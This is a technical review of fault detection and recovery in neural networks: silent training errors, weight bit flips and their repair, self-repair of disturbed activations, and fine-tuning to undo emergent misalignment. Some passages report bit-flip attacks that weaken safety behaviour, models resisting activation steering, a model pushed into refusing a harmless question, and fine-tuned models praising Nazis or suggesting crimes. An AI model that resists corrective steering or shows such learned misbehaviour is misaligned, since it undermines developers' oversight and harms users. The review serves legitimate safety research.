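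The main test trained Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from random starting weights on six GPUs, with 813 injections over about as many steps. Each injection corrupted either 10 or 100,000 numbers. The comparison included a new implementation of Altenbernd and colleagues' method. The table shows how far the final loss was from the fault-free run's.

| Model and size of fault | No protection | Method of Altenbernd and colleagues | *TrainSDC* |
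|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 10 numbers | +0.017 | +0.011 | −0.00004 |
| Llama, 100,000 numbers | Diverged | +0.005 | +0.0006 |
| Qwen, 10 numbers | +0.023 | +0.014 | +0.000004 |
| Qwen, 100,000 numbers | Diverged | +0.004 | +0.0006 |

*TrainSDC* added 1.65% to the training time of Llama and 6.76% to that of Qwen. The method of Altenbernd and colleagues added 12.1% and 11.2%, compared with about 1% or less in their own tests. The models, hardware and implementation differed between the two sets of tests, so neither reliably estimates the method's overhead in other systems. The designers of *TrainSDC* also set up the test in which the older method did worse, although an alarm based on update size could plausibly miss many small forward-pass errors.

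*TrainSDC* missed some faults even though the final loss was normal. When injections corrupted 10 numbers, the alarms detected only 43% of forward-pass faults in Llama and 41% in Qwen. When they corrupted 100,000, the alarms detected 86% and 78%. The duplicate calculation detected every fault in the queries and keys, but many of the missed faults were in the attention scores and proportions computed from them. Training evidently tolerated most of the undetected faults, though the weights ended slightly different from those of the fault-free runs. As in the recomputation experiments, the program injected no faults while repeating a step.

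### Rejecting harmful updates

The controller in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* checks each proposed update by measuring the loss on 16 fixed examples that are not in the training data. If this loss exceeds its running average over earlier accepted updates by more than a tolerance ε, the controller rejects the update and restores the last accepted weights and optimizer state. Restoring only the weights would leave corrupted averages in the optimizer state, which would continue to affect later steps.

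A small image classifier and a small transformer were each trained for 250 steps. Starting at step 120, the experimenter multiplied all gradients by 300 for ten steps. On average over 20 random seeds, the controller reduced the peak loss and shortened the recovery. Without the controller, the image classifier's weights remained unusually large until the end of the run. These tests were small and covered only one artificial and very obvious fault, and the manuscript has not been peer reviewed.

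The mathematical guarantee is also weak because it limits how far the loss on the 16 examples can rise in each step, but not over the whole run. With ε = 0.1, it would allow an increase of 25 over 250 steps. A corrupted gradient that mainly inflates AdamW's running average of squared gradients might also pass the check, because it slows later learning without immediately making the model much worse. The controller would then save the damaged optimizer state as its new safe copy.

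Unlike recomputation, rejection can also help against bad data. The controller can reject an update from wrongly labelled data if the update raises the loss on the 16 examples enough. But it may not stop a long period of slightly wrong data, because every accepted update shifts the average the controller uses to judge the next one.

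## Experiments that corrupt and repair stored weights

Ordinary inference never rewrites a model's weights, so a flipped bit in one of them affects every later answer until a program or an operator replaces the value. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) compared such flips with brief errors in calculation, using three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. With no faults, the models solved an average of 42.4% of HumanEval's programming problems. The average was 40.2% when one bit flipped in an activation while the model processed the problem, and 38.2% when the bit flipped in a weight, because the wrong weight also disturbed every later step of the answer.

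On multiple-choice questions, where the first word determines the answer, the order reversed, and flips in activations did more harm than flips in weights. In one science test, a flip in an activation just before that word reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 73.4%, while a flip in a weight reduced it only to 75.8%. But each trial covered a single answer, so these figures exclude the harm a corrupted weight does to later answers.

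Repairing a model involves detecting an error, finding the damaged weights and restoring their correct values. Reloading the whole model from a clean copy removes the need to find the damaged weights, but it can be slow. A 16-gigabyte model with 8 billion weights takes 160 seconds to transfer at 100 megabytes per second. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repair only the damaged weights or to make a wrong weight less harmful.

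### Error-correcting memory

Many computers repair single flipped bits in hardware. Their memory stores check bits, each recording whether a group of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. The groups overlap so that each bit belongs to a different combination of them. In a small code with seven bits, the first group contains bits 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second contains bits 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third contains bits 4, 5, 6 and 7. If a single bit has flipped and only the first and third checks fail, it must be bit 5, because no other bit belongs to exactly those two groups. Flipping it back restores the exact value, which is state recovery.

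In *MILR*, Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020) tested the common version of this code, which adds 7 check bits to every 32-bit weight and can repair one flipped bit in each. In a network for handwritten digits with about 1.67 million weights, accuracy began to fall once more than about 1 bit in 100,000 was wrong. Above that rate, it becomes likely that some weights have two flipped bits, which the code cannot repair. The chance that any weight in the network has two is only 12% at 1 bit in 100,000, but at 1 in 10,000 about 12 weights would be expected to.

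Huang and colleagues note that not every GPU or on-chip memory has full error correction. Some cloud servers also encrypt their memory in 128-bit blocks, and a flipped bit that escapes correction scrambles the whole block during decryption. That can destroy four 32-bit weights at once, far more than the error-correcting code can repair.

### Reconstructing weights from stored outputs

Ponader and colleagues designed MILR to repair this larger kind of damage by calculating a layer's lost weights from its inputs and outputs. Suppose that a neuron has the weights 3 and 5. For the test input (2, 7), its output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 = 41, and the operators store this number. If a fault later destroys the second weight, they can calculate it as (41 − 6)/7 = 5. If the fault destroys both weights, they need a second equation, which another test input provides. For the input (1, 1), the stored output is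 8, and only the weights 3 and 5 give both 41 and 8.

Each additional test input lets MILR recover one more weight per neuron. MILR is designed to restore entire layers, so it needs as many test inputs as a neuron has weights. In the digit network, the largest layer has 256 neurons with 6,400 weights each. Restoring it completely requires 6,400 test inputs with 256 outputs each, and these outputs take up as much storage as the weights. MILR saves space elsewhere, for example by regenerating the test inputs from a random seed, but it still stored 6.81 megabytes for this network, compared with 6.68 megabytes for a plain backup.

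Convolutional layers need less extra data because they apply the same few weights at many positions in an image. The first layer of the digit network uses each set of 9 weights at 676 positions, which gives 676 equations for 9 unknowns. A later layer has only 100 equations for every 288 weights, so MILR can't solve for all of them. It uses stored checksums to locate the damaged weights, then solves only for those.

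In a network for small photographs, Ponader and colleagues flipped 1 bit in 2,000. Accuracy was then 16.9% of its fault-free level with error-correcting memory, 80.2% with MILR and 100% with both. The two methods work well together because MILR can repair only one damaged layer between two saved intermediate results. Error-correcting memory corrects most single flips first, which leaves fewer damaged layers.

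MILR does not quite achieve state recovery, because rounding errors can make the weights it calculates differ slightly from the originals. In about 21% of the tests on the digit network, it also missed at least one damaged layer, although accuracy still returned to 99.9% of its fault-free level. For a network like this one, a plain backup with checksums would need about the same storage and restore every weight exactly.

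### How LM-Fix finds and restores a weight

In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) reconstructed weights from much less data by assuming that only a few weights in each layer are wrong. Their system can restore up to 50 weights per layer, so it needs 50 test inputs instead of thousands. For neurons with 4,096 weights each, storing 50 outputs per neuron takes about 1.2% as much space as the weights, if each output is as large as a weight. In whole models, the extra memory for recovery was 1.9% to 5%.

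To detect faults, LM-Fix runs the model on a fixed test input, for example 200 tokens (words or parts of words). It can do this after every answer, before the user receives it, or at longer intervals. It compares the last layer's output with a stored reference, and any difference raises an alarm. LM-Fix then takes four steps:

1. It clears the processor's cache and repeats the test, in case only a temporary copy of a weight was wrong.
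2. If the difference remains, it compares the output of each layer with a stored reference to find the damaged layer.
3. It searches the rows and columns of that layer's weight table.
4. It solves equations for the suspect weights, writes the results into the model and generates the user's answer again.

The search by row and column also works on the small example. Suppose the neuron with weights 3 and 5 has a neighbour with weights 4 and 1, so the table has rows (3, 5) and (4, 1). With the test input (2, 7), the rows give 41 and 15, and the columns, (3, 4) and (5, 1), give 34 and 17. If a flipped bit changes the 5 to 1, the rows give 13 and 15, and the columns give 34 and 9. Only the first row and the second column have changed, so the wrong weight is where they cross. LM-Fix then calculates the original weight from the stored row output, as (41 − 6)/7 = 5.

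When several weights are faulty, healthy weights can be flagged too. If two wrong weights are in different rows and columns, the flagged rows and columns cross at four points, two of which hold healthy weights. This does no harm, because solving the equations gives the healthy weights their original values.

LM-Fix reads the bits of each weight as a whole number to avoid the rounding errors that floating-point arithmetic causes in MILR. The bfloat16 number 1, for example, is stored as 0011111110000000, which is 16,256 when read as a whole number. Sums and products of whole numbers are exact as long as they fit into the available bits, so the solution matches the original weight bit for bit, and LM-Fix achieves state recovery for the weights it repairs.

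### How many faults LM-Fix detects

Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Longer test inputs detected more flips but took more time, as these results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters show.

| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
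| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 tokens | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

LM-Fix reports detecting more than 94% of single-bit flips. The average in 200-token tests was 94.7%, but rates for individual models ranged from 91.1% to 99.8%, and five of the ten models were below 94%. These tests added between about 1% and 7.7% to the running time. When several bits flipped at once, detection came close to 100%.

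Most of the undetected flips were in the lowest bits of the weights. They caused no meaningful change in perplexity, at least one at a time, but the stored weights remain wrong. A checksum over the weights would detect these flips but miss an error in the arithmetic, which LM-Fix can detect because its test runs the whole model.

Repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading the full model. If bits keep flipping after repairs, as they might in a defective memory chip, LM-Fix alerts the operators. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately to weaken a model's safety behaviour. Tahmasivand and colleagues tried such attacks on one model with 3 billion parameters, and LM-Fix detected every attack and repaired the damage.

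Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) object in *BitFlipScope* that a single fixed test input may leave some weights unused. This objection is serious, since even with 1,000 tokens, the test missed about 2% of the flips in the 8-billion-parameter model. They also object that the equations assume linear layers, but this matters less because nearly all of a language model's weights are in large matrices that the model applies as linear functions.

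### Repair without a clean copy

LM-Fix needs reference data from before the model was damaged. BitFlipScope, built by Karamat and colleagues, can also work without it, using only the damaged model and some questions with known answers.

It makes use of the way transformers combine their layers. A transformer consists of a stack of blocks, and each block adds its own contribution to the numbers it receives. If *h* is the input to a block and *F*(*h*) its contribution, BitFlipScope changes the output to

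*h* + α*F*(*h*),

where α is normally 1. It tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 on one block at a time and measures the loss. In a healthy block, these changes have little effect. In the damaged blocks that Karamat and colleagues tested, the loss rose sharply when α was above 1 and fell when it was below 1, since a smaller share of a harmful contribution does less harm. BitFlipScope adds up the sizes of the loss changes for each block and flags any block whose total is far above the median.

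The test identified the damaged block in all eight single-fault cases, four in a model with 3 billion parameters and four in one with 8 billion. It can't locate the faulty weight within the block, so BitFlipScope sets α to 0, which switches off the block's entire contribution. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | Before the fault | After one flipped bit | With the block switched off |
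|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| 8 billion parameters | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the damaged models probably failed to produce a usable answer to most questions. Switching off the block takes little effort and restored at least 80% of the lost accuracy, but this is only partial performance recovery. The wrong weight remains in memory, and in the smaller model the method disables about 100 million weights to stop one from affecting the output.

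Karamat and colleagues chose bits with a large effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can locate subtler damage. They also measured recovery only on MMLU. A model without one of its blocks could regain much of its knowledge but still behave differently in other ways, such as in which requests it refuses.

BitFlipScope can restore the weights themselves if it has a clean copy of the model. It runs the clean and damaged models on the same inputs and looks for the first block where their internal values clearly diverge. After narrowing the search to one part of that block, it compares checksums of the weight tables and examines only the tables that differ. In a model with 16 blocks, this reduces the number of comparisons from about 1.9 billion to 17 million. Replacing the damaged table with the clean one restored the original accuracy in every case.

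If operators stored a checksum for each table in advance, they can find the damaged table without running a second model. Searching by internal values is more useful when they have a clean copy but no checksums, or when moving the whole copy would take too long.

### Codes within the weights

In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) build redundancy into a network's existing weights without adding more. They slightly adjust a layer's weights, during or after training, to satisfy certain equations. After a fault, some of these equations no longer hold.

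For example, three weights *a*, *b* and *c* might have to satisfy *a* + *b* + *c* = 0 and *a* + 2*b* + 4*c* = 0, as 2, −3 and 1 do. If a fault changes the −3 to 1, the two sums become 4 and 8. If only one weight is wrong, the first sum is the error, and the ratio 8/4 = 2 shows that the wrong weight is *b*, which is multiplied by 2 in the second sum. Subtracting 4 from *b* restores −3.

This shortcut no longer works when many weights are wrong, so Lu and colleagues search for the corrections with the smallest total absolute size that make all the equations hold again. This approach relies on most weights being intact.

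Some of the equations also make errors easy to detect while the network is running. If the last row of a weight table equals minus the sum of all the other rows, the layer's outputs add up to zero for every input. A different total means there is an error in the weights or the calculation. On real hardware, rounding keeps the total from being exactly zero, so the check needs a small tolerance and can miss tiny errors.

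Lu and colleagues protected the first layer of a digit classifier, which had 200,704 weights, and the output layer of a classifier for small photographs, which had 5,120. Both networks stayed close to their fault-free accuracy with up to 210 wrong weights, about 4% of the smaller layer. The smaller layer's weights had to satisfy 1,012 equations for error correction, which used up about a fifth of the layer's freedom to fit the data but hardly affected the network's accuracy.

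The method is meant for state recovery, but Lu and colleagues reported accuracy and did not compare the repaired weights with the originals. Correction also takes more computation than it does in ordinary error-correcting memory. It is still unclear whether the method is practical for tables with millions of weights, as in language models.

### Limiting the harm of a wrong value

Range restriction prevents extreme activations without repairing the fault that causes them. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, which limits activations to the range they had on a sample of the training data. If the highest value in that sample was 10 and a fault changes an activation from 2 to 1,026, Ranger reduces it to 10. The value is still wrong, but the rest of the network can often tolerate an error of this size.

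In one test, a fault changed a car-steering network's output from the correct angle of 156.58 degrees to −46.47, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91. Across six image classifiers, Ranger cut the share of faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%, while adding only about 0.5% more calculations on average. It was less effective in one of two steering networks, where it cut the share from 20.4% to 7.4%. That network's final function could turn a small remaining error into a large change of angle.

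Chen and colleagues tested Ranger by injecting faults only into the results of calculations, because they assumed other methods already protect the memory. A damaged weight could cause an extreme activation in every forward pass, and Ranger would have to limit it each time.

In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) restrict the weights instead, passing each one through a function such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Memory holds the unrestricted weights, and the network applies the function each time it reads them, including during training. If a flipped exponent bit turns a stored weight of 0.0078 into about 10^36, the network uses a weight of 1, which is still 128 times too large but no longer overwhelms the whole layer.

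They tested ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11.7 million weights, by flipping 1 in every 100,000 bits of its stored weights, about 3,700 in total. Without tanh, accuracy on photographs from 1,000 categories fell from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. With tanh, it fell from 70.3% to 67.3%. Adapting the existing network to tanh took only five more passes through the training data.

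*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) proposes multiplying weights by a constant before storing them and dividing by it when the network reads them. A bit flip may then shrink a value instead of enlarging it, as with the scaled gradients in *TrainSDC*. For example, multiplying 2^−7 by 1,024 gives 8, whose highest exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the value.

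With all three methods, wrong weights stay in memory and accumulate. When Fuengfusin and Tamukoh flipped 1 bit in 10,000, ResNet18 lost more than half its accuracy even with tanh.

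## Experiments that disturb a network's activations

A wrong activation can spread through the rest of the network within a single forward pass, and in a language model its effects can last until the end of the answer. Experiments show that later layers often offset part of a disturbance. However, these layers tend to preserve the network's current behavior, whether or not its developers intended it.

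### How a disturbance spreads through a transformer

The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The final list determines a score for each possible next token. Suppose one number in the list is 4 and the remaining layers add 1, −2 and 3, which gives 6. If a fault adds 5 to the number and the later layers still add the same amounts, the result is 11, so the whole error reaches the end. Unless the list is rescaled, the error shrinks only if later layers change what they add.

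A network can also enlarge a difference in its activations. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) made small word changes in 500 texts and compared the activations of BERT, a 12-layer language model, before and after. The average difference grew with depth, except at the last layer. But a changed word is a real difference in the input, which the network should not remove, so this result is weak evidence of how it treats errors.

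A disturbance can outlast its cause in two ways. A language model writes one token at a time and caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a fault disturbs one token's residual stream in layer 10, the keys and values that later layers compute for this token may also be wrong, and every later token can attend to them. The fault may also make the model write a wrong token, which then becomes part of its input. Recomputing the cache from the text removes the wrong keys and values but leaves the wrong token in place.

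### What happens when a component is removed

To measure how later layers respond, researchers replace one component's output with its output for an unrelated text, a form of ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this to the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

They compared two quantities. A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the predicted token, with all other components held fixed. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the final score once the later layers have recalculated their outputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

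self-repair = change in the final score − change in the direct effect.

Suppose that a component adds 1.0 to the score of "baseball". An ablation removes this contribution, but the final score falls by only 0.3. Self-repair is then −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7, so the later layers have offset 70% of the loss. If "baseball" and one other word each had a 50% probability before the ablation, the probability of "baseball" would fall to 43%, compared with 27% without self-repair.

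When McGrath and colleagues ablated parts of the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. In one example, they ablated the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 then contributed much more. They called this the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads.

Compensation depended strongly on depth. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them changed the final score a lot, because many later layers rely on their output. Few components come after the last layers to compensate for their ablation. The relationship between compensation and direct effect was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation. From layer 14 onwards, compensation was on average smaller than the direct effect, so the repair was incomplete.

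Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute a separate attention pattern. They used ordinary text instead of factual prompts, including a million tokens for a model with a billion parameters. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. When the same head was removed, later components sometimes offset almost none of its lost direct effect and sometimes more than all of it, which improved the prediction. A network that offsets 70% of disturbances on average may therefore offset much more or less of any particular one.

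### Where the compensation comes from

Different mechanisms can produce the same fall of 0.3. A later head may take over the missing component's function, or later neurons that normally suppress part of what the component adds may stop doing so when it is gone.

| Mechanism | Score contributed before ablation | Score contributed after ablation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup head takes over | 1.0 from the component | 0.7 from the backup head | 0.3 |
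| Neurons stop suppressing | 1.0 from the component, −0.7 from the neurons | 0 | 0.3 |

Only the backup head repairs anything. In the suppression case, the component and the neurons together contributed 0.3, and the ablation removes all of it. The formula still gives a self-repair of 0.7 because it compares this fall of 0.3 with the component's direct effect of 1.0.

McGrath and colleagues found that attention accounted for more of the compensation after ablations in earlier layers, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from reduced suppression. The most regular compensation therefore mostly did not replace what the ablation had removed.

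Rushing and Nanda traced much of the reduced suppression to a few neurons. In a model with 7 billion parameters and 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differ between texts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

Normalization also contributes. Before computing the scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. If the size is *S* before the ablation and *S*′ after it, and only this rescaling responds, then

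change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

If the old score is 10, the lost direct effect is 1.0 and the stream shrinks by about 7%, then *S*/*S*′ is 1.078. The score changes by 0.78 − 1.078, or about −0.3, even if no other head or neuron responds. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

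However, rescaling cannot restore a lost answer, because it multiplies every token's score by the same factor (ignoring constant offsets). If a wrong word had a score of 9.5 in this example and the ablation did not affect the contributions to that score, the right word would score 9.0 against the wrong word's 9.5 without rescaling, and 9.7 against 10.2 with it.

Nobody has established why networks compensate. McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components and so favour networks that can do without them. Another possibility is that several heads can perform the same task and each responds if the task is still undone, so a later head takes over when the first is removed. Rushing and Nanda found some evidence for this view, but heads with certain basic functions did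 not seem to have a backup. They also warn that some apparent repair may be a by-product of putting the network into a state that no real text produces.

These ablations are also milder than many hardware faults. The substituted output comes from real text and has a normal size, whereas an activation with a flipped exponent bit can be enormous.

### How far activations can move before the output changes

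*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activations after the first layer from one prompt's values to another's. The output hardly changed within certain regions and changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Networks with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although it flipped hundreds or thousands of internal switches.

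The size of the safe range depends on the direction of the disturbance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in an early layer of six language models. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the effect near the end of the network crossed a threshold. Some directions had a meaning, obtained by comparing sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and others were random.

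Language models probably represent more concepts than their residual stream has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere slightly. To work well, later layers should remove this interference but keep real signals. In theory, pushing the activations towards a single concept should therefore have more effect than pushing them equally far towards a mixture of concepts.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarized the difference with an exponent *p*. If a network is equally sensitive to two directions, a push halfway between them must be larger by a factor of about

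2^(1/2 − 1/*p*)

to have the same effect. If *p* is 2, the factor is 1 and only the size of the push counts. For random directions *p* was about 2, and for the meaningful ones it was about 2.3, which gives a factor of 1.05. The models were therefore only about 5% more tolerant of such a mixture. The result is important as a sign of error correction, but the extra protection for any one pair of directions is slight.

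*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Wes Gurnee in which the direction of an error also mattered. Replacing an activation with an approximate reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than adding a random error of the same size. Tests with random noise may therefore underestimate the harm from structured errors.

A network tolerates a disturbance if its activations stay within a safe range, and recovers if activations outside the normal range return to it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for recovery in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They created artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones and inserted them into models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Real activations usually grow moderately in length from layer to layer.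 The artificial ones shrank at many layers at first, but after further layers grew at nearly the same rate as real ones.

Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the layers move unusual activations into normal regions. The evidence is indirect, because an activation could grow at a normal rate and still be abnormal in other ways. An artificial activation also has no correct value to return to. Like Dijkstra's ring, the network may settle in a different state from the one it started in, but in a language model a region that is normal for one prompt can be wrong for another.

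### When the network settles into the wrong behaviour

Finlayson and colleagues also showed that a brief disturbance can have a lasting effect on behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the activations for refusals and helpful answers occupied different regions. The researchers asked the model a harmless question, why the sky is blue, and pushed its activations towards refusal only at the first token of the answer. The model refused to answer, and its activations at later tokens mostly lay in the refusal region without any further push.

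The disturbance lasted one token, but the model did not return to answering the question. The experiment does not separate the effect of cached values from the effect of the words already written, and the published example covers only one question. Still, it shows that attraction towards a stable region can preserve a fault's effect as well as remove it.

The mechanisms of self-repair do not depend on what the developers want. Normalization enlarges the scores of harmful and harmless words alike, and a backup head can take over a function that contributes to a bad answer. If fine-tuning on insecure code has made a model give harmful advice, these mechanisms could make that behaviour more robust too. They can keep a model's current behaviour stable, but restoring the intended behaviour requires a reference for it.

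### Correcting activations with a controller

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, add such corrections deliberately. To estimate where normal activations lie, they train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, for each layer they control. It learns from clean images and their correct labels, so it reconstructs normal activations well and moves unusual ones towards the nearest normal values. During inference, a controller uses the difference between an activation and its reconstruction to compute a correction before the next layer receives the activation.

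For example, suppose normal activations consist of two equal numbers, and an error changes (3, 3) to (3, 5). The nearest normal activation is (4, 4), so the correction is (1, −1). This reduces the distance to (3, 3) from 2 to about 1.41. The controller can't remove the rest of the error, because (4, 4) is also a normal activation.

The full method chooses the corrections for all layers together. It minimises the sum, over the layers, of

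½ (remaining distance from normal)² + (*c*/2) (size of the correction)²,

where *c* discourages large corrections. If a single layer is corrected on its own and normal activations lie on a flat surface, the fraction *c*/(1 + *c*) of the error pointing away from the surface remains. With the value used in the experiments, *c* = 0.001, that is about 0.1%. The part of the error that lies along the surface remains in full, however many layers the controller corrects.

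The tests used attacks that make small, carefully chosen changes to the inputs of image classifiers. Each attack limits the change to each pixel, the Euclidean size of all changes, or the sum of their absolute sizes. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without the controller and then with it.

| Network | No attack | Limit per pixel | Limit on Euclidean size | Limit on sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
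| ResNet-18, 10 classes | 94.7 → 92.8 | 0 → 63.9 | 0 → 82.1 | 0 → 75.8 |
| The same, trained to resist attacks | 82.4 → 87.5 | 48.7 → 66.6 | 58.8 → 79.9 | 9.9 → 42.9 |
| Wide ResNet, 100 classes, trained to resist attacks | 57.0 → 56.8 | 25.0 → 30.8 | 29.5 → 39.2 | 3.2 → 16.4 |
| EfficientNet-b0, 200 classes | 57.7 → 59.9 | 0.2 → 46.1 | 1.7 → 49.9 | 5.9 → 50.4 |

The gains are large, but the attacker in these tests knew the classifier and not the controller. An attacker who knew both could look for changes that lead to another normal-looking activation. The method also depends on a good estimate of normal activations. With a less suitable autoencoder, ResNet-18 classified only 83.0% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 92.8% in the table. These experiments disturbed the input, so they do not show how well the controller would handle a bit flip deep inside the network.

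The corrections also slow inference by a factor of about *n* in a basic version that optimizes them over *n* rounds, which Chen and colleagues consider too slow for practical use. Their faster version makes three forward and backward passes for each input, with ten small updates to the correction at every layer in each pass. It still needs several times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

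### Recovery from errors in generated text

Language models can sometimes detect disturbances to their activations without a separate controller. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models could identify which sentence's activations the researchers had disturbed. Most models assigned the disturbed sentence a higher probability than the undisturbed version, so it did not stand out as improbable. These experiments tested detection, which helps recovery only if it changes what the model does next.

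In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain various topics while pushing their activations towards an unrelated subject at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability but began to write about body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although a stray reference to optics remained.

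When its activations were disturbed, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 attempts. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 answers without a disturbance. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses answers that returned to the subject without one.

In this experiment the disturbance continued throughout the answer. In a second test, closer to a transient fault, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of answers that had gone off topic, inserted them as the start of a new answer and let the undisturbed model continue. The model explicitly restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. When the disturbance continued, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of the restarts improved the answer.

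The wrong text alone was enough to trigger a correction, and correction worked much better once the model was no longer disturbed. Even then, the output usually contained no explicit correction. The test may have made correction easier, because the inserted passages came from answers that the disturbed model had later corrected. The rates may also not apply to errors in reasoning, because a wrong number in the middle of a calculation can look normal, whereas a sudden change of subject is easy to recognise.

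After a restart, the new text helps keep the answer on topic. McKenzie and colleagues compared continuations under the same disturbance and had another model rate their relevance. The average rating was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary passage on the right subject, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Earlier text on the right subject therefore explains about half of the improvement. The corrective wording may explain the rest, or the restart may activate other processes in the network.

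Instructing a model to stop and return to the subject raised the share of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues tried one fine-tuning recipe, which was less effective. After training on examples of self-correction, an 8-billion-parameter model restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer did not rise.

Greater resistance to disturbances can be undesirable, because developers can shift activations on purpose to make a model safer. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a helpful shift from a harmful one. They tested shifts towards irrelevant subjects, so it is still unknown how strongly a model would resist one meant to correct harmful behaviour.

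## Experiments on restoring behaviour by fine-tuning

The self-repair described in the previous section keeps a network's current behaviour stable, even when that behaviour comes from bad training data. Developers usually try to restore the intended behaviour through recovery fine-tuning, which trains the model on good examples of it.

Fine-tuning can restore lost capability very well. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues deleted the smallest weights of an image classifier with 61 million weights, retrained the others and repeated the two steps. With about a ninth of its weights left, the network was as accurate as before. The deleted weights stayed at zero, so the network regained its performance without regaining its original state. This recovery was easy to check because the test images were of the same kind as the training images. Recovery is harder to check in a language model, because fine-tuning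 on good examples from one subject may have to correct the model's answers on every other subject.

### How narrow bad data causes broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

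Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money. Its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect by suggesting that a model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. A malicious character would write insecure code, so making this character more prominent lowers the loss on the bad examples. The same character also gives bad answers to other questions. To test this, they looked for directions in GPT-4o's activations that became more active after training on bad examples. One responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.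 Pushing the normal model along this direction made it give malicious answers, and pushing misaligned models the opposite way suppressed such answers.

Not every model becomes broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on insecure code with two random seeds each. Two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with only one.

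### OpenAI's reversal experiment

To reverse the damage, Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further, in one run on secure code and in another on correct health advice. A second model graded answers to 44 questions, marking them as misaligned if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After 35 steps, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code (a single ambiguous case) and to 0.5% with health advice.

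The paper is inconsistent about how many examples this took. At four examples per step, 35 steps use 140 examples, but the text gives 120, a summary table gives 200, and the abstract gives "a few hundred". Even 300 would be a twentieth of the number of bad examples.

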